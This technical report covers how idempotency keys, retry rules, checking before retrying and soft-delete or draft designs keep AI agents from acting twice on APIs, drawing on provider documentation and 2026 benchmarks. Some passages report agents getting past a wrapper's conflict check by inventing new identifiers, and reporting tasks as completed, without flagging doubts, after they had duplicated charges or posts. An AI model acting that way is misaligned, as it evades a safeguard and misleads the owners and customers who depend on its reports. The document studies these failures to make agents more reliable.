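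Waiting works if the provider guarantees that no request stays in progress for longer than some limit *Δ*. The agent can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ*, check, and decide safely, but few APIs document such a limit.

If a service acts at most once on each idempotency key, and an agent repeats a charge request with the same key until it gets an answer, the charge happens exactly once. The retries ensure that it goes through, and the shared key prevents a duplicate. In Li's tests, agents reused the original key in 432 retries after a slow request, and none of these produced a duplicate. The proof assumes that the service keeps every key permanently, but real providers delete them.

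### What the server does with a key

The provider has to do most of the work. For the $1,200 renewal, its server could proceed as follows.

1. The server looks for the key among those that the same account has already used. Including the account keeps two customers with the same key apart, and stops an attacker from guessing a key to obtain someone else's stored reply.
2. If the server finds the key, it compares the new request with a stored fingerprint of the first one. The fingerprint can be a checksum of the whole request or of selected fields, such as the amount and the subscription number.
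3. If the key is new, the server opens a database transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. In that transaction it records the key and fingerprint, makes the charge and stores the reply.
4. The server commits the transaction and sends the reply. If the same request arrives again with the same key, it sends the stored reply without charging again.

The key and the charge belong in the same transaction because the server may crash at any point. If it recorded the key first and crashed before charging, it would reject every retry and the subscription would lapse. If it charged first and crashed before recording the key, the retry would charge the customer again.

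A real card payment is harder because the bank's systems cannot take part in the server's transaction. The server has to record that it is about to charge the card, then send its own idempotency key to the bank. After a crash, the server is as uncertain as the agent about whether the charge went through, and has to find out what the bank did.

Jena and colleagues leave the database design to the provider and specify how the server should respond:

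| What arrives | Response in the draft | What the caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| A new key | The normal result | Continue |
| A known key with the same request, after the first has finished | A response consistent with the completed request | Continue without repeating the action |
| A known key with the same request, while the first is still running | 409 Conflict | Wait and retry with the same key |
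| A known key with different content | 422 Unprocessable Content | Find out what happened to the first request before sending a corrected one |
| No key, where the endpoint requires one | 400 Bad Request | Add a key and send the request again |
| An expired key | No specific code | Check the provider's rules before retrying |

An agent that treats every error as a failure may retry with a new idempotency key. After a 409, this is a mistake because the first request is still running and a new key can start a second charge. After a 422, a new key is appropriate only if the first request neither succeeded nor is still in progress.

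Reusing an expired key may not produce an error. The payment company Nuvei stores the response for fifteen minutes, then treats any later request with the same key as a new operation. If an agent waited twenty minutes for a person to approve its retry, the key would no longer prevent the action from happening twice.

### Stripe's rules

Stripe runs two versions of its API side by side, and version 1 contains most of the endpoints. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 saves the status code and body of the first response once the endpoint has begun to execute, and returns them for every retry with the same key. If Stripe rejects a request before executing it, for example because a parameter is invalid, it saves nothing, and the caller can correct the request and try again.

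Stripe keeps version 1 keys for at least 24 hours. After that it may delete them, and it treats a request with a deleted key as a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one. They should instead look up the payment, inspect the request in the dashboard, or check the notifications that Stripe sends to their servers. If the outcome is still unclear, they should contact support before repeating the operation.

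The saved response doesn't always tell an agent whether its action succeeded. A 500 error means that something went wrong on Stripe's side, and the customer may or may not have paid. As long as Stripe keeps that response, retrying with the same key avoids a second charge but returns the same 500. Stripe may later repair the operation and send a notification, but the saved response doesn't change.

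Version 2 of Stripe's API handles retries better than version 1. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, idempotency keys work for 30 days, and when a caller retries a request that failed or partly failed, Stripe tries to finish the work. It then returns an updated response, or an explanation if it can no longer complete the request.

Replayed responses can mislead an agent that has since reversed the action. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes returning the original response even when the underlying state has changed. If an agent charges a customer, refunds the money and then retries the charge with its old key, it will get the original success response, even though the money has been refunded. In version 1 of its API, Stripe marks replayed responses with the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true". This helps only if the tool passes the header on to the agent.

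### The IETF draft and the incompatible forms in use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on a common format for idempotency keys for six years. Jena and Dalal (2020) made the first proposal, *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field*, in November 2020, and the IETF's *I-D Action* (2021) announced a working group version the following July. Drafts expire after six months, and version 07, dated 15 October 2025, had expired by the time version 08 appeared on 22 October 2026. Version 08 is still a working group draft and expires on 25 April 2027, so providers have no finished standard to follow.

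The only important change in version 08 concerns retries sent after the first request has finished. Version 07 of *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) recommended returning the result of the completed operation, whether success or error. Version 08 recommends a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent". This appears to allow for services like version 2 of Stripe's API, which can complete a failed request on a retry. The new wording is rather vague, since the request is the server's only evidence of the user's intent, and the draft lists the wording as still open for discussion.

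Providers expect the key in different places. PayPal uses a header called PayPal-Request-Id, Square puts the key in the request body, and Shopify uses a directive, a kind of annotation, in its GraphQL API. Even APIs that use the same header name can format the key differently. The IETF draft on the Idempotency-Key header requires quotation marks around the key. Stripe's documentation helped inspire that draft, but Stripe's example has no quotation marks.

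Their rules also differ in ways that could cause mistakes. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* sets a window of 30 minutes, much shorter than Stripe's. Ripple's *Idempotency* describes removing the key after a failure so that the caller can try again, whereas Whop, an online marketplace, replays the error. If a caller reuses a key with different content, Whop returns a 400 instead of a 422. Another provider, Scripe, returns a 409, which under the draft means that the first request is still running. A client written for the draft would wait and retry, getting the same refusal until the key expired, when the request could run as a new one.

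Some APIs ignore keys, so a client cannot assume that sending one has any effect. Sah and colleagues attached keys to every call that changed something, but only three of their twelve test workflows had endpoints that used them to detect duplicates. A key is also useless if the agent adds it only after the first attempt has timed out, because the service has nothing to match it to (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*).

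### Who should create the key?

In ordinary software, a library often creates the key. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes a Ruby library that retries failed requests automatically and sends a key with them. This prevents retries within a single call to the library from repeating the action. If the library stops retrying and the agent uses the payment tool again, the library creates a new key. For retries that span several calls, Stripe tells developers to create and store the key themselves.

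Letting the language model choose the identifiers is risky. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, continue tasks in 17 episodes where an agent's code had failed after some of its calls had already taken effect. The model labeled each operation with an identifier. A wrapper around the API returned the stored result for a repeated identifier, or reported a conflict if the operation's details had changed. The model caused harm in six episodes without the wrapper and in five with it, which is no detectable improvement. In another version of the test, the wrapper reported a conflict on three repeats of finished work, and each time the model got past it by making up a new identifier.

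Larger models do better, but they still make mistakes. Li found two retries in which the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both duplicated the action. Much more often, the agent sent the first attempt without a key. Liu and colleagues showed models an invalid key alongside the correct one. When they labelled the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna safely reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when they labelled it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

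Li suggests having the harness, the program that runs the model and executes its calls, keep one key for each intended action. If the model supplies a different key on a retry, the harness replaces it with the stored one. The model then doesn't have to copy the key correctly, but the harness still has to recognize that the second call is a retry.

### Keeping the key after a restart

The key must survive an agent crash. *Agent libOS* (2026), which proposes an operating layer for agents, requires the system to save a durable record of the intended action before sending anything to the provider. If there is no record after a restart, the system never sent the request. If there is a record and the system may have begun sending, it treats the outcome as unknown until the provider supplies evidence, and never takes a timeout or crash as proof that nothing happened.

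A local record alone cannot resolve that uncertainty. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on different machines, tested four recovery methods six times each. In each run, an agent crashed just after an outside service had completed the third of six steps, but before the agent had recorded this. Every run eventually produced the right output, but across all 24 runs the service recorded 174 effects where 144 would have been enough. The six runs that combined a journal with stable keys on the service's side produced no duplicates.

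An agent can avoid repeating an action and still not know the outcome of its first attempt. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) compared two versions of an agent system in 100 trials each. Both kept a record of actions and used a service that rejected duplicates, but only one checked with the service after a crash. Neither version repeated an action, but the one that checked recovered every time, while the other never established the outcome.

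The record also has to be stored outside anything the agent can rewind. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a restored agent may otherwise create a new reference number for the same bank transfer, and the bank will treat it as a new payment.

### Reworded retries and identical purchases

One way to avoid storing a key is to calculate it from the request, so that the same request always produces the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the formula *k* = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket). A hash turns its input into a short code that changes completely if any part of the input changes. This can work well for a traditional program, which sends the same bytes on every retry.

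An agent may reword a request when it retries. If it describes the $1,200 payment first as "Annual renewal" and then as "Renewal for 2027", the hash changes and the service charges twice. The time bucket causes a similar problem, because a request sent just before the end of one period and retried just after it gets a different key, even if the wording is identical.

Building the key from fewer fields helps it match when an agent rewords a repeated request. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool's developer chooses the fields, so a payment's key could depend on the amount and recipient but not the description. If the same key appears again within 24 hours, the tool returns the earlier result. With that key, however, a second payment of the same amount to the same recipient within 24 hours will not go through, even if the customer intends it.

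Trofimov and Novikov estimated both kinds of error using recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They examined 30 cases in which an agent had done harm while recovering from a partial failure. Most of the duplicate calls had exactly the same arguments as the originals, although one agent created copies of the same address under new names. Keys calculated from the arguments would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, depending on which fields the keys included. They would also have matched calls that the task required in 30 episodes, most of which involved no harm. In one, an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again for the next order.

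AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2021) announced an article by Malcolm Featonby on making retries safe. According to a passage quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, a customer who sends two identical requests for a server may want two identical servers. Amazon therefore prefers an identifier supplied by the caller, who knows whether the second request is a retry.

For an agent, the key should likewise identify the purchase the user wanted, whatever words the agent uses to request it. Stripe suggests deriving a key from something like the ID of a shopping cart, and a harness could create one when the user approves a purchase. A second purchase would then need its own approval and key. If the agent can buy another item without approval, the harness has to ask the model whether a request is a retry or a new purchase, and the model may answer wrongly. Unless the agent explicitly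 asks for another purchase, it is safer to assume a retry and return the earlier result, clearly marked as a replay, because a mistake then delays the second purchase instead of charging the customer another $1,200.

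## Does avoiding duplicate actions depend on the model or on the API?

Avoiding duplicate actions depends on both the model and the API. A good model usually avoids repeating a request if the agent can check what happened to the first one. When checking can't establish that, even the best models often act twice, and the API has to prevent the duplicate. The evidence comes mainly from two studies published in autumn 2026, UndoBench by Sah and colleagues and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by Jiapeng Li.

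### Separating ability from recovery

An agent that fails after a lost acknowledgement may have recovered badly, or it may never have been able to do the task. To tell these apart, Sah and colleagues ran every task twice from the same starting point, once undisturbed and once with a single fault. For each pair of runs *i*, *C*ᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded without the fault and 0 if it failed, and *F*ᵢ records the same for the run with the fault. The conditional recovery success rate is

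CRSR = Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks when no fault occurs, and 40 of those 80 when one does, its recovery rate is 50%. The other 20 tasks don't count. A run succeeds only if it ends in the right state and no action took effect twice.

The main test used 12 workflows that Sah and colleagues had kept aside while developing the benchmark. They ran two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in two agent frameworks with three recovery methods: plain retries, retries with an idempotency key, and a journal in which the agent's software recorded its own actions. They repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 2,880 pairs of runs. In every run with a fault, the service carried out the action but the confirmation got lost.

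Without the fault, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs. With it, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they had shown they could handle. Plain retries produced a duplicate in 53% of runs. The results for individual workflows varied enormously:

| Workflow | What stops a repeated call from acting twice | Recovery with plain retries | Recovery with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch traffic to a new version of a cloud service | The second call sets the same value again | 100% | 100% |
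| Tag a software release in Git | Git rejects a second tag with the same name | 100% | 100% |
| Send a notice to several web addresses | Idempotency key | 100% | 100% |
| Renew a subscription | Idempotency key | 40% | 100% |
| Send an international wire transfer | Idempotency key | 65% | 100% |
| Change a database's structure and log the change | The database rejects some duplicates | 52% | 73% |
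| Renew a customer's service agreement | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Allocate a bank dividend | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Page staff about an urgent problem | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Copy a file to another storage area | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Escalate a support ticket | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Swap one stored file for another | Nothing | No result, because the agents never managed the task | No result |

The Llama models are small, but the low recovery rate is not limited to small models. Sah and colleagues repeated the test with two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These models completed 79% of the undisturbed runs, but their recovery rate with plain retries was only 21%, about half the Llama models' 43%.

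UndoBench provides less evidence about the models' own judgement, because plain retrying followed a fixed procedure of up to three attempts with growing pauses. That procedure, rather than the model, probably determined many of the retries. The benchmark also doesn't test undoing, despite its name. Sah and colleagues left out compensation because the agents had no registered operations that reversed earlier ones, and they list a fault during compensation among the cases still to be studied.

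### Keys that the service ignores

Adding keys raised the Llama models' recovery rate from 43% to 53%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the two payment workflows. Only three of the twelve endpoints honoured keys, and one of those already had a perfect record with plain retries. On the commercial models, keys raised recovery from 21.5% to 33.2%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Sah and colleagues corrected for testing several methods.

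They then changed the services so that all twelve honoured keys, and ran the same commercial models on the same workflows. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, or 741 of 762 cases, and none of the 960 runs with a fault produced a duplicate. In 17 of the 21 failures, the request to the model failed before the agent called any tool. In the other four, the service suppressed the duplicate, but the model produced an unusable call later in the workflow.

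This is strong evidence that the services had been limiting the agents' performance. But the size of the improvement depends on which workflows were chosen. If eight of the twelve endpoints had honoured keys from the start, the first figure would have been much higher. The uncertainty is also large, because 20 runs of the same workflow are not 20 independent tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recovery with plain retries runs from 3% to 44%.

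The benchmark also made keys easy to use, because its software calculated each one from the task, the tool and the arguments. As with other calculated keys, an intended second purchase would get the same key as the first and be treated as a retry.

### Operations that stop halfway

The timing of the fault also matters. When it occurred before the service had changed anything, the commercial models recovered in 77% to 79% of cases with every method, and they created no duplicates in any workflow they could do. Resending the request is the right response in that situation, and the more elaborate methods did not improve the results.

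Faults in the middle of an operation were much harder to recover from. Sah and colleagues tested these faults on the four workflows in which an operation could stop partway and leave something unfinished. Plain retries, keys and the journal failed in all 933 cases. A fourth method, which checks the state of the service before retrying, recovered in 25.9% of cases.

All of those successes came from one workflow, the switch to a new version of a cloud service. The check found that the new version was already running, so the agent didn't deploy it again and went on to redirect the traffic. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command had left behind a lock file that kept Git from continuing. Knowing this would not have been enough, because the agent also needed an operation for removing the lock. The storage service's lookup didn't show partly uploaded files, so the agent uploaded the file again.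 In the database, a partly created table didn't match the catalogue the agent consulted.

The zero for keys understates what they can do, because none of these four services honoured idempotency keys and Sah and colleagues didn't repeat the test with services that did. Ordinary keys, which only let a service recognize finished requests, probably would not have helped. But a service can also finish incomplete work when a request comes back with the same key. Li tested this on batches of database rows that failed partway through. Agents created duplicate rows in 25% of runs with the original service, and in none when a repeated key made the service resume the batch.

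### When looking reveals what happened

Li's study leaves more decisions to the model. It simulates six services, covering social media, billing, support tickets, e-mail, a database and software deployment. In one task, the agent has to announce a release on two social platforms, open a ticket and send an e-mail. The simulator causes one of twelve kinds of fault at the service, and a ledger records every effect, including those that are never reported to the agent. Li collected 25,930 runs with nine models.

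Some of the faults come in matched pairs, in which the agent sees the same timeout whether the action took effect or never ran. An agent therefore can't score well simply by refusing to retry. The agents' first moves agreed in 87% of matched pairs, about as often as in two runs of the same version, so the timeout didn't reveal whether the action had taken effect.

When models could check the service to see whether an action had succeeded, the stronger ones usually listed recent posts or charges before acting again. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, while two weaker ones did so in 18%. The rates rose to 8% and 47% when the service reported an internal failure after an action that had succeeded.

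The table shows how often each model duplicated an action. The first column combines lost acknowledgements, misleading errors and batches that stopped partway.

| Model | Looking reveals the outcome | The first request takes effect late | The network delivers the request twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
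| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li also estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in duplicates. For faults where checking reveals the outcome, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the API's rules for 30%. For faults where it doesn't, the rules accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. Li added this split after the planned analysis, which combined all the faults and attributed 36% to the rules and 9% to the model. The raw rates in the table show the same pattern as the split.

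These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because every task ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a model can resolve by checking the system's state. Most of the increase came from the weaker models.

Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated actions in 14% of these runs but in 66% of UndoBench's runs with plain retries. The tasks differ, but the gap is probably mainly because UndoBench's retry procedure gave the model less opportunity to check whether an action had already gone through. Similarly, when Li added automatic retries beneath the model, as many client libraries do, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library had repeated the action before the model saw any error. AWS warns that in software for running multi-step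 workflows, a setting that runs a step at most once applies to each attempt, so a retry strategy can still run the step again.

### Making the agent check before it retries

A developer can enforce a check for whether an action already happened, instead of relying on the model to make one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that inspects the service after an error that leaves the outcome unclear. If the action is missing, the wrapper resends the request with an idempotency key. One model, Gemini Flash-Lite, carried out two office tasks in 300 runs. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% for activating a customer's account and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice.

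The comparison favored the wrapper, because the unprotected agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. When Li applied the same rule to agents that were free to check for themselves, it made almost no difference to the three stronger models, which mostly took the same care without being forced to. With the rule, the weakest model, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, did every action exactly once in 62% of runs, up from 59%.

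The wrapper study also tested checking without retrying, but only on the customer task. This version succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying. The differences are too small to show that retrying is harmful, but each retry creates another chance for something to go wrong. Reporting an unfinished task may be better than risking a second welcome message.

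After their main study, Sah and colleagues added a method in which the agent checks before retrying. In one UndoBench test, it recovered in every case after a lost acknowledgement, across the eleven workflows that the agents could do. In seven of those workflows the agent had no way to check, and the method succeeded by not retrying, which was the right choice because every request in this test had already taken effect. In another test, with the commercial models on four of the same workflows, the method recovered in 75% of cases.

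*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested how much checking helps different models by changing only the interface and keeping the task, fault and model the same. Letting agents check the result against the service's actual state reduced false final claims by 28 percentage points on average. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors. This fits Li's finding that the model matters most when the evidence is available.

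However, a lookup can return out-of-date information. When an acknowledgement was lost and Li's agents checked whether the action had gone through before repeating it, they still duplicated it in 13.4% of runs if the lookup could lag, compared with 0.8% if it was always current. Removing warnings about these delays from the tool descriptions raised the overall duplicate rate from 22% to 34% in a matched set of runs.

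When agents had no way to look up an action, they duplicated it in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% when they had a lookup but no protection against repetition. They usually asked the human operator if there was no lookup, but trusted what they saw if there was one. An unreliable lookup can therefore be worse than none, although the simulated operator always knew the truth and a real one often would not.

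### When the first request is still on its way

In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and published it again. Ninety seconds after the first attempt, the original request took effect and a second copy appeared. The agent had checked before retrying, as a careful person would, and it reported the task as completed.

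A better model could not reliably avoid duplicate actions. Li's proof applies to any agent that can only check the system's state and resend requests, but always finishes the job. Such an agent must eventually resend a request that will never take effect, and until then a delayed request can look exactly the same. If the delay has no limit, the original request may still take effect after the agent resends it, however long the agent waited.

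Wang states the general condition. Let *h* and *h′* be two histories, such as a request that died and one that is still on its way. Γ(*h*) is what the agent sees through the interface after history *h*, and *A*(*h*) is the set of actions that would then be safe and correct. The agent has no guaranteed way forward when

Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅

The two histories look the same, but no single action is right in both. A stronger model can only guess which history is more likely. The provider can remove the problem by making the histories look different, for example with a status endpoint that reports requests still in progress. It can also make one action right in both, as an idempotency key does for a retry.

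A status endpoint has to report pending requests to help prevent duplicate actions. Li tested a checker that always had accurate information about the service's current state but none about requests in transit. It still allowed duplicates in 46% of the runs with late requests.

An agent can also avoid duplicates by never resending a late request. Of the 84 runs where agents did this, 99% ended with a single effect. But if the first request failed, the job stays undone unless a person steps in.

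Waiting is enough when the delay has a known limit. When every late request took exactly 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With a key on every write, agents got the right result in 92% of runs and took under a minute.

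Agents were poor at timing the wait themselves. In 123 runs they waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them produced a duplicate. In most of these runs, the agent had waited for the post to appear in the list, but it timed the wait from the error rather than from when the post took effect. If a post takes effect 90 seconds late and then needs up to three minutes to appear in the list, an agent that checks three minutes after the error may still not find it.

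A safeguard can make this worse if its description overstates what it does. Li added a layer that told the model the layer would verify an action before allowing an identical retry. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of the runs with late requests, down from 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer couldn't detect pending requests either.

The order of the options also affects whether models retry. Liu and colleagues asked models what to do after a timeout when a search had found nothing and there was no key. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 93% of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%. Both chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. The prompts didn't explain that the search might be out of date, and the models answered without extended reasoning, so these rates may not carry over to a full agent.

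Tests of single decisions can also mislead in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to resolve the situation in all 128 decisions in a related test, but it duplicated 65% of late requests in Li's longer tasks.

When the network delivers a single request twice, the agent has no decision to make because it receives a normal confirmation. Every model in Li's study had a duplicate rate of about three quarters or more for this fault. Only the service can recognize the second copy, and to do so it needs a key that the agent sent with the original request.

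### A key on every write

In Li's original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of write that could cause duplicates accepted a key. Li then made all eleven accept one and reran four of the models without telling them to use keys.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with a key on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
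| Late request | 61% | 9% |
| Batch that stops partway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents attached a key in 98% of these runs, so they used the protection when the service offered it. Li also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in four harnesses, including the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Its duplicate rate was 35% to 37% in each harness with the original services and zero in all four with keys. A company worried about duplicates will therefore gain little from switching harnesses if the services its agents call still ignore keys.

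Wang found a similar effect with other models and tasks. Interfaces that identify each action and suppress repeats reduced duplicates by 57 percentage points when a reply was lost after the action took effect. The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. When Wang repeated the test on a real SQLite database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and the stronger ones none. Wang chose situations in which these features should matter, so the results don't show how often agents would benefit in ordinary use.

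The same caution applies to Li and UndoBench, which both caused faults deliberately, usually one per run, and did not measure how often real requests take effect late or arrive twice. A provider whose requests almost never stay in progress after a timeout would gain far less from keys than the 61% suggests. But a real outage can produce several faults together, including one during recovery.

Li's tasks came from only twelve templates, and both studies used simulated services whose keys worked perfectly. Real keys expire, and providers handle them differently, so 97% recovery is closer to a best case than a typical result. The direction of the result is still convincing because it held in separate experiments with different models and tasks.

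### Agents that report success after a duplicate

Li's agents had to end each task by reporting a status, a short summary and any operations whose outcome they were unsure about. Agents caused at least one duplicate in 1,279 runs of the main experiment. They reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs, and in 80% they also listed no uncertain operations.

The agents didn't appear to take more care with irreversible actions. After an unclear error, they repeated an e-mail or comment without checking whether the first attempt had worked in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. This difference could be due to chance.

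A refund or delete endpoint can't fix a duplicate until someone notices it. An owner who reads that the task is complete has no reason to look for a second charge, and the customer may be the first to find it, after the undo window has closed.

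## How can a provider make actions reversible by default?

A provider can make an action reversible by leaving time between the agent's request and the moment its effect becomes permanent. Several common designs do this, but they differ in how much changes during that time and in what happens if nobody acts. The second difference matters a lot with agents, because an agent that has crashed or mistakenly treated its task as finished won't send another call.

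| Design | During the undo window | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The item is hidden but recoverable | The provider destroys the item |
| Version history | The new version is in use and the old one is recoverable | The new version stays in use |
| Draft or staged change | Nothing has changed for anyone else | The change never happens |
| Delayed sending | The message waits on a server | The message goes out |
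| Card authorization | The customer's bank reserves the money | The bank releases the money |
| Try-confirm-cancel | The provider reserves a seat or an item | The provider releases the reservation |

### Soft delete with an undelete call

Google's *Soft delete*, number 164 in a series of guidelines for API designers, describes this design. The delete call only marks an item as deleted, and returns it with the time of deletion and the time when the service will purge it. A second endpoint, Undelete, restores the item. The service can purge items after a fixed period such as 30 days, let users set the date, or keep deleted items indefinitely, but it should document which it does.

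Returning the purge date is a small feature that prevents real confusion, and it would have spared the Railway customer meirelon the repeated deletions.

In April 2026 Google added an optional third endpoint, Expunge, which destroys an item immediately. It requires a separate permission from ordinary deletion, so a company can let an agent delete items but not expunge them.

Google Drive's API lets a program either move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. According to Google, a program moves a file to the trash by setting the field "trashed" to true and can restore it within 30 days by setting the field to false. The delete call bypasses the trash, and Google warns that using it on a folder also deletes everything inside that belongs to the user. The delete call has the more obvious name, but an agent that uses it can't undo the deletion.

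Roboflow, which hosts tools for training computer vision models, announced in May 2026 that deleted projects, versions, and Workflows now spend 30 days in a trash, and that programs can restore them through the API (*Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, 2026). Deleting a project also cancels any training jobs it is running. Restoring the project presumably doesn't restart them, so a successful restore may not undo everything the deletion did.

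### A file deleted at noon

Suppose a service follows Google's guideline and keeps deleted files for 30 days. If an agent deletes a file called "budget" at noon on 1 June, the reply contains the file's details, including a purge time of noon on 1 July.

At 12:01 the agent lists the folder, and the file is missing because listings leave out deleted items unless the caller asks for them. Requesting the file directly still returns it, along with its deletion date. If the agent never received the reply to its first deletion request and tries again, it gets a "not found" error, the same error it would get for a file that never existed. It can then request the file directly to find out whether the file was deleted. The caller can also set an option that makes a repeated deletion succeed.

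At 12:05 the agent tries to create a new file with the same identifier, but the request fails because the deleted file still has that identifier. On 20 June a colleague calls Undelete, which restores the file. Retrying the call returns a 409 error because the file is no longer deleted, and an agent could easily misread this as a failed restoration. If nobody had called Undelete, the service would have purged the file at noon on 1 July. Anyone with the expunge permission could have permanently deleted it sooner.

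Google's own Cloud Storage, a service for storing companies' files, keeps deleted files for seven days by default instead of 30. Customers can choose any period up to 90 days or turn the feature off.

| | Google Drive | Cloud Storage, set to 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | People the owner shared it with can still open it | Nobody can read it until someone restores it |
| Finding it | It is in the owner's trash, which other users can't view | Listings omit it unless the caller asks for deleted files |
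| Reusing the name | No conflict, because calls identify files by ID | A new file can take the name, but restoring the old one may replace it |
| Storage | It counts towards the owner's storage | The customer pays the same rate as for a live file |
| Permanent deletion | The owner can empty the trash at any time | Impossible until the 30 days are over |

Google tells Drive users that moving a shared file to the trash doesn't end other people's access. An agent that has shared a file by mistake therefore also has to remove their permissions. In Cloud Storage, deleting the file cuts off access immediately.

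Cloud Storage is also stricter about purging. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, shortening the retention period doesn't affect files already deleted. But deleting the project that contains the files removes their soft-delete protection, so Google Cloud recommends locking the project or keeping backups in another one. A provider that adds an undo at one level therefore has to check whether a deletion at the level above makes that undo impossible.

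### Version history and point-in-time restore

Version history can recover a file that an agent has overwritten with nonsense, because the service keeps the old content whenever someone changes it. Basic soft delete covers only deleted files. Cloud Storage can combine the two. With versioning turned on, deleting a file turns its current content into an old version, and only deleting that old version starts the soft-delete period. Even without versioning, Cloud Storage's soft delete covers overwritten files.

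Point-in-time restore returns a set of data to how it was at a chosen moment. It suits an agent that has changed thousands of records over an afternoon, since nobody has to find each change. *Data Integrity*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, explains why this is hard to offer in general. An application may keep its data in several databases that don't share a clock or backup schedule, and each damaged item may need restoring to a different moment. The chapter uses the term "a chimera" for a system that does all this within normal limits on speed and cost.

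A common compromise is to take snapshots several hours apart and keep them for a few days, and to make cheaper copies every two days and keep those longer. Restoring a snapshot also removes any work other people have done since, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment, so someone has to merge the old data with the new. Live replicas, the extra copies that keep a service running when a machine fails, can't replace snapshots because they copy the mistaken deletion within moments.

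### Drafts and delayed sending

A provider can't undo the delivery of a message, so it has to prevent it. The most reliable way is to save the message as a draft, which isn't delivered until someone sends it.

Google has applied this idea to agents. Google's *New* (2026) announced a public preview of MCP servers for its office software on 1 May. In Google's *MCP Reference*, the Gmail tools include one that creates a draft but none that sends an e-mail or permanently deletes one. An agent can draft replies, but its owner has to send them. The Google Chat server does let agents send replies, so a company that uses both can't assume that all of Google's MCP tools are safe.

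Delayed sending holds a message for a set time so that someone can cancel it. Gmail's "undo send" lasts at most 30 seconds, which is enough for a person who notices a mistake right after clicking but of little use to someone who reads an agent's log an hour later. Longer delays are technically easy. Nylas, which connects other companies' software to e-mail services, stores scheduled messages on its own servers until they are due. The important difference from a draft is that a delayed message goes out even if its owner is away.

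A dry run reports what a call would do without doing it. Google's guidelines include an option for this called validate_only. A dry run can reveal that an agent has picked the wrong database, but it can't undo the real call afterward. The situation can also change between the dry run and the real call.

### Card holds

Card payments have long had a reservation step. In an authorization, the merchant asks the customer's bank to set aside an amount, which the merchant collects later in a step called capture. Until then, the merchant can cancel, or void, the authorization, and the bank releases the money.

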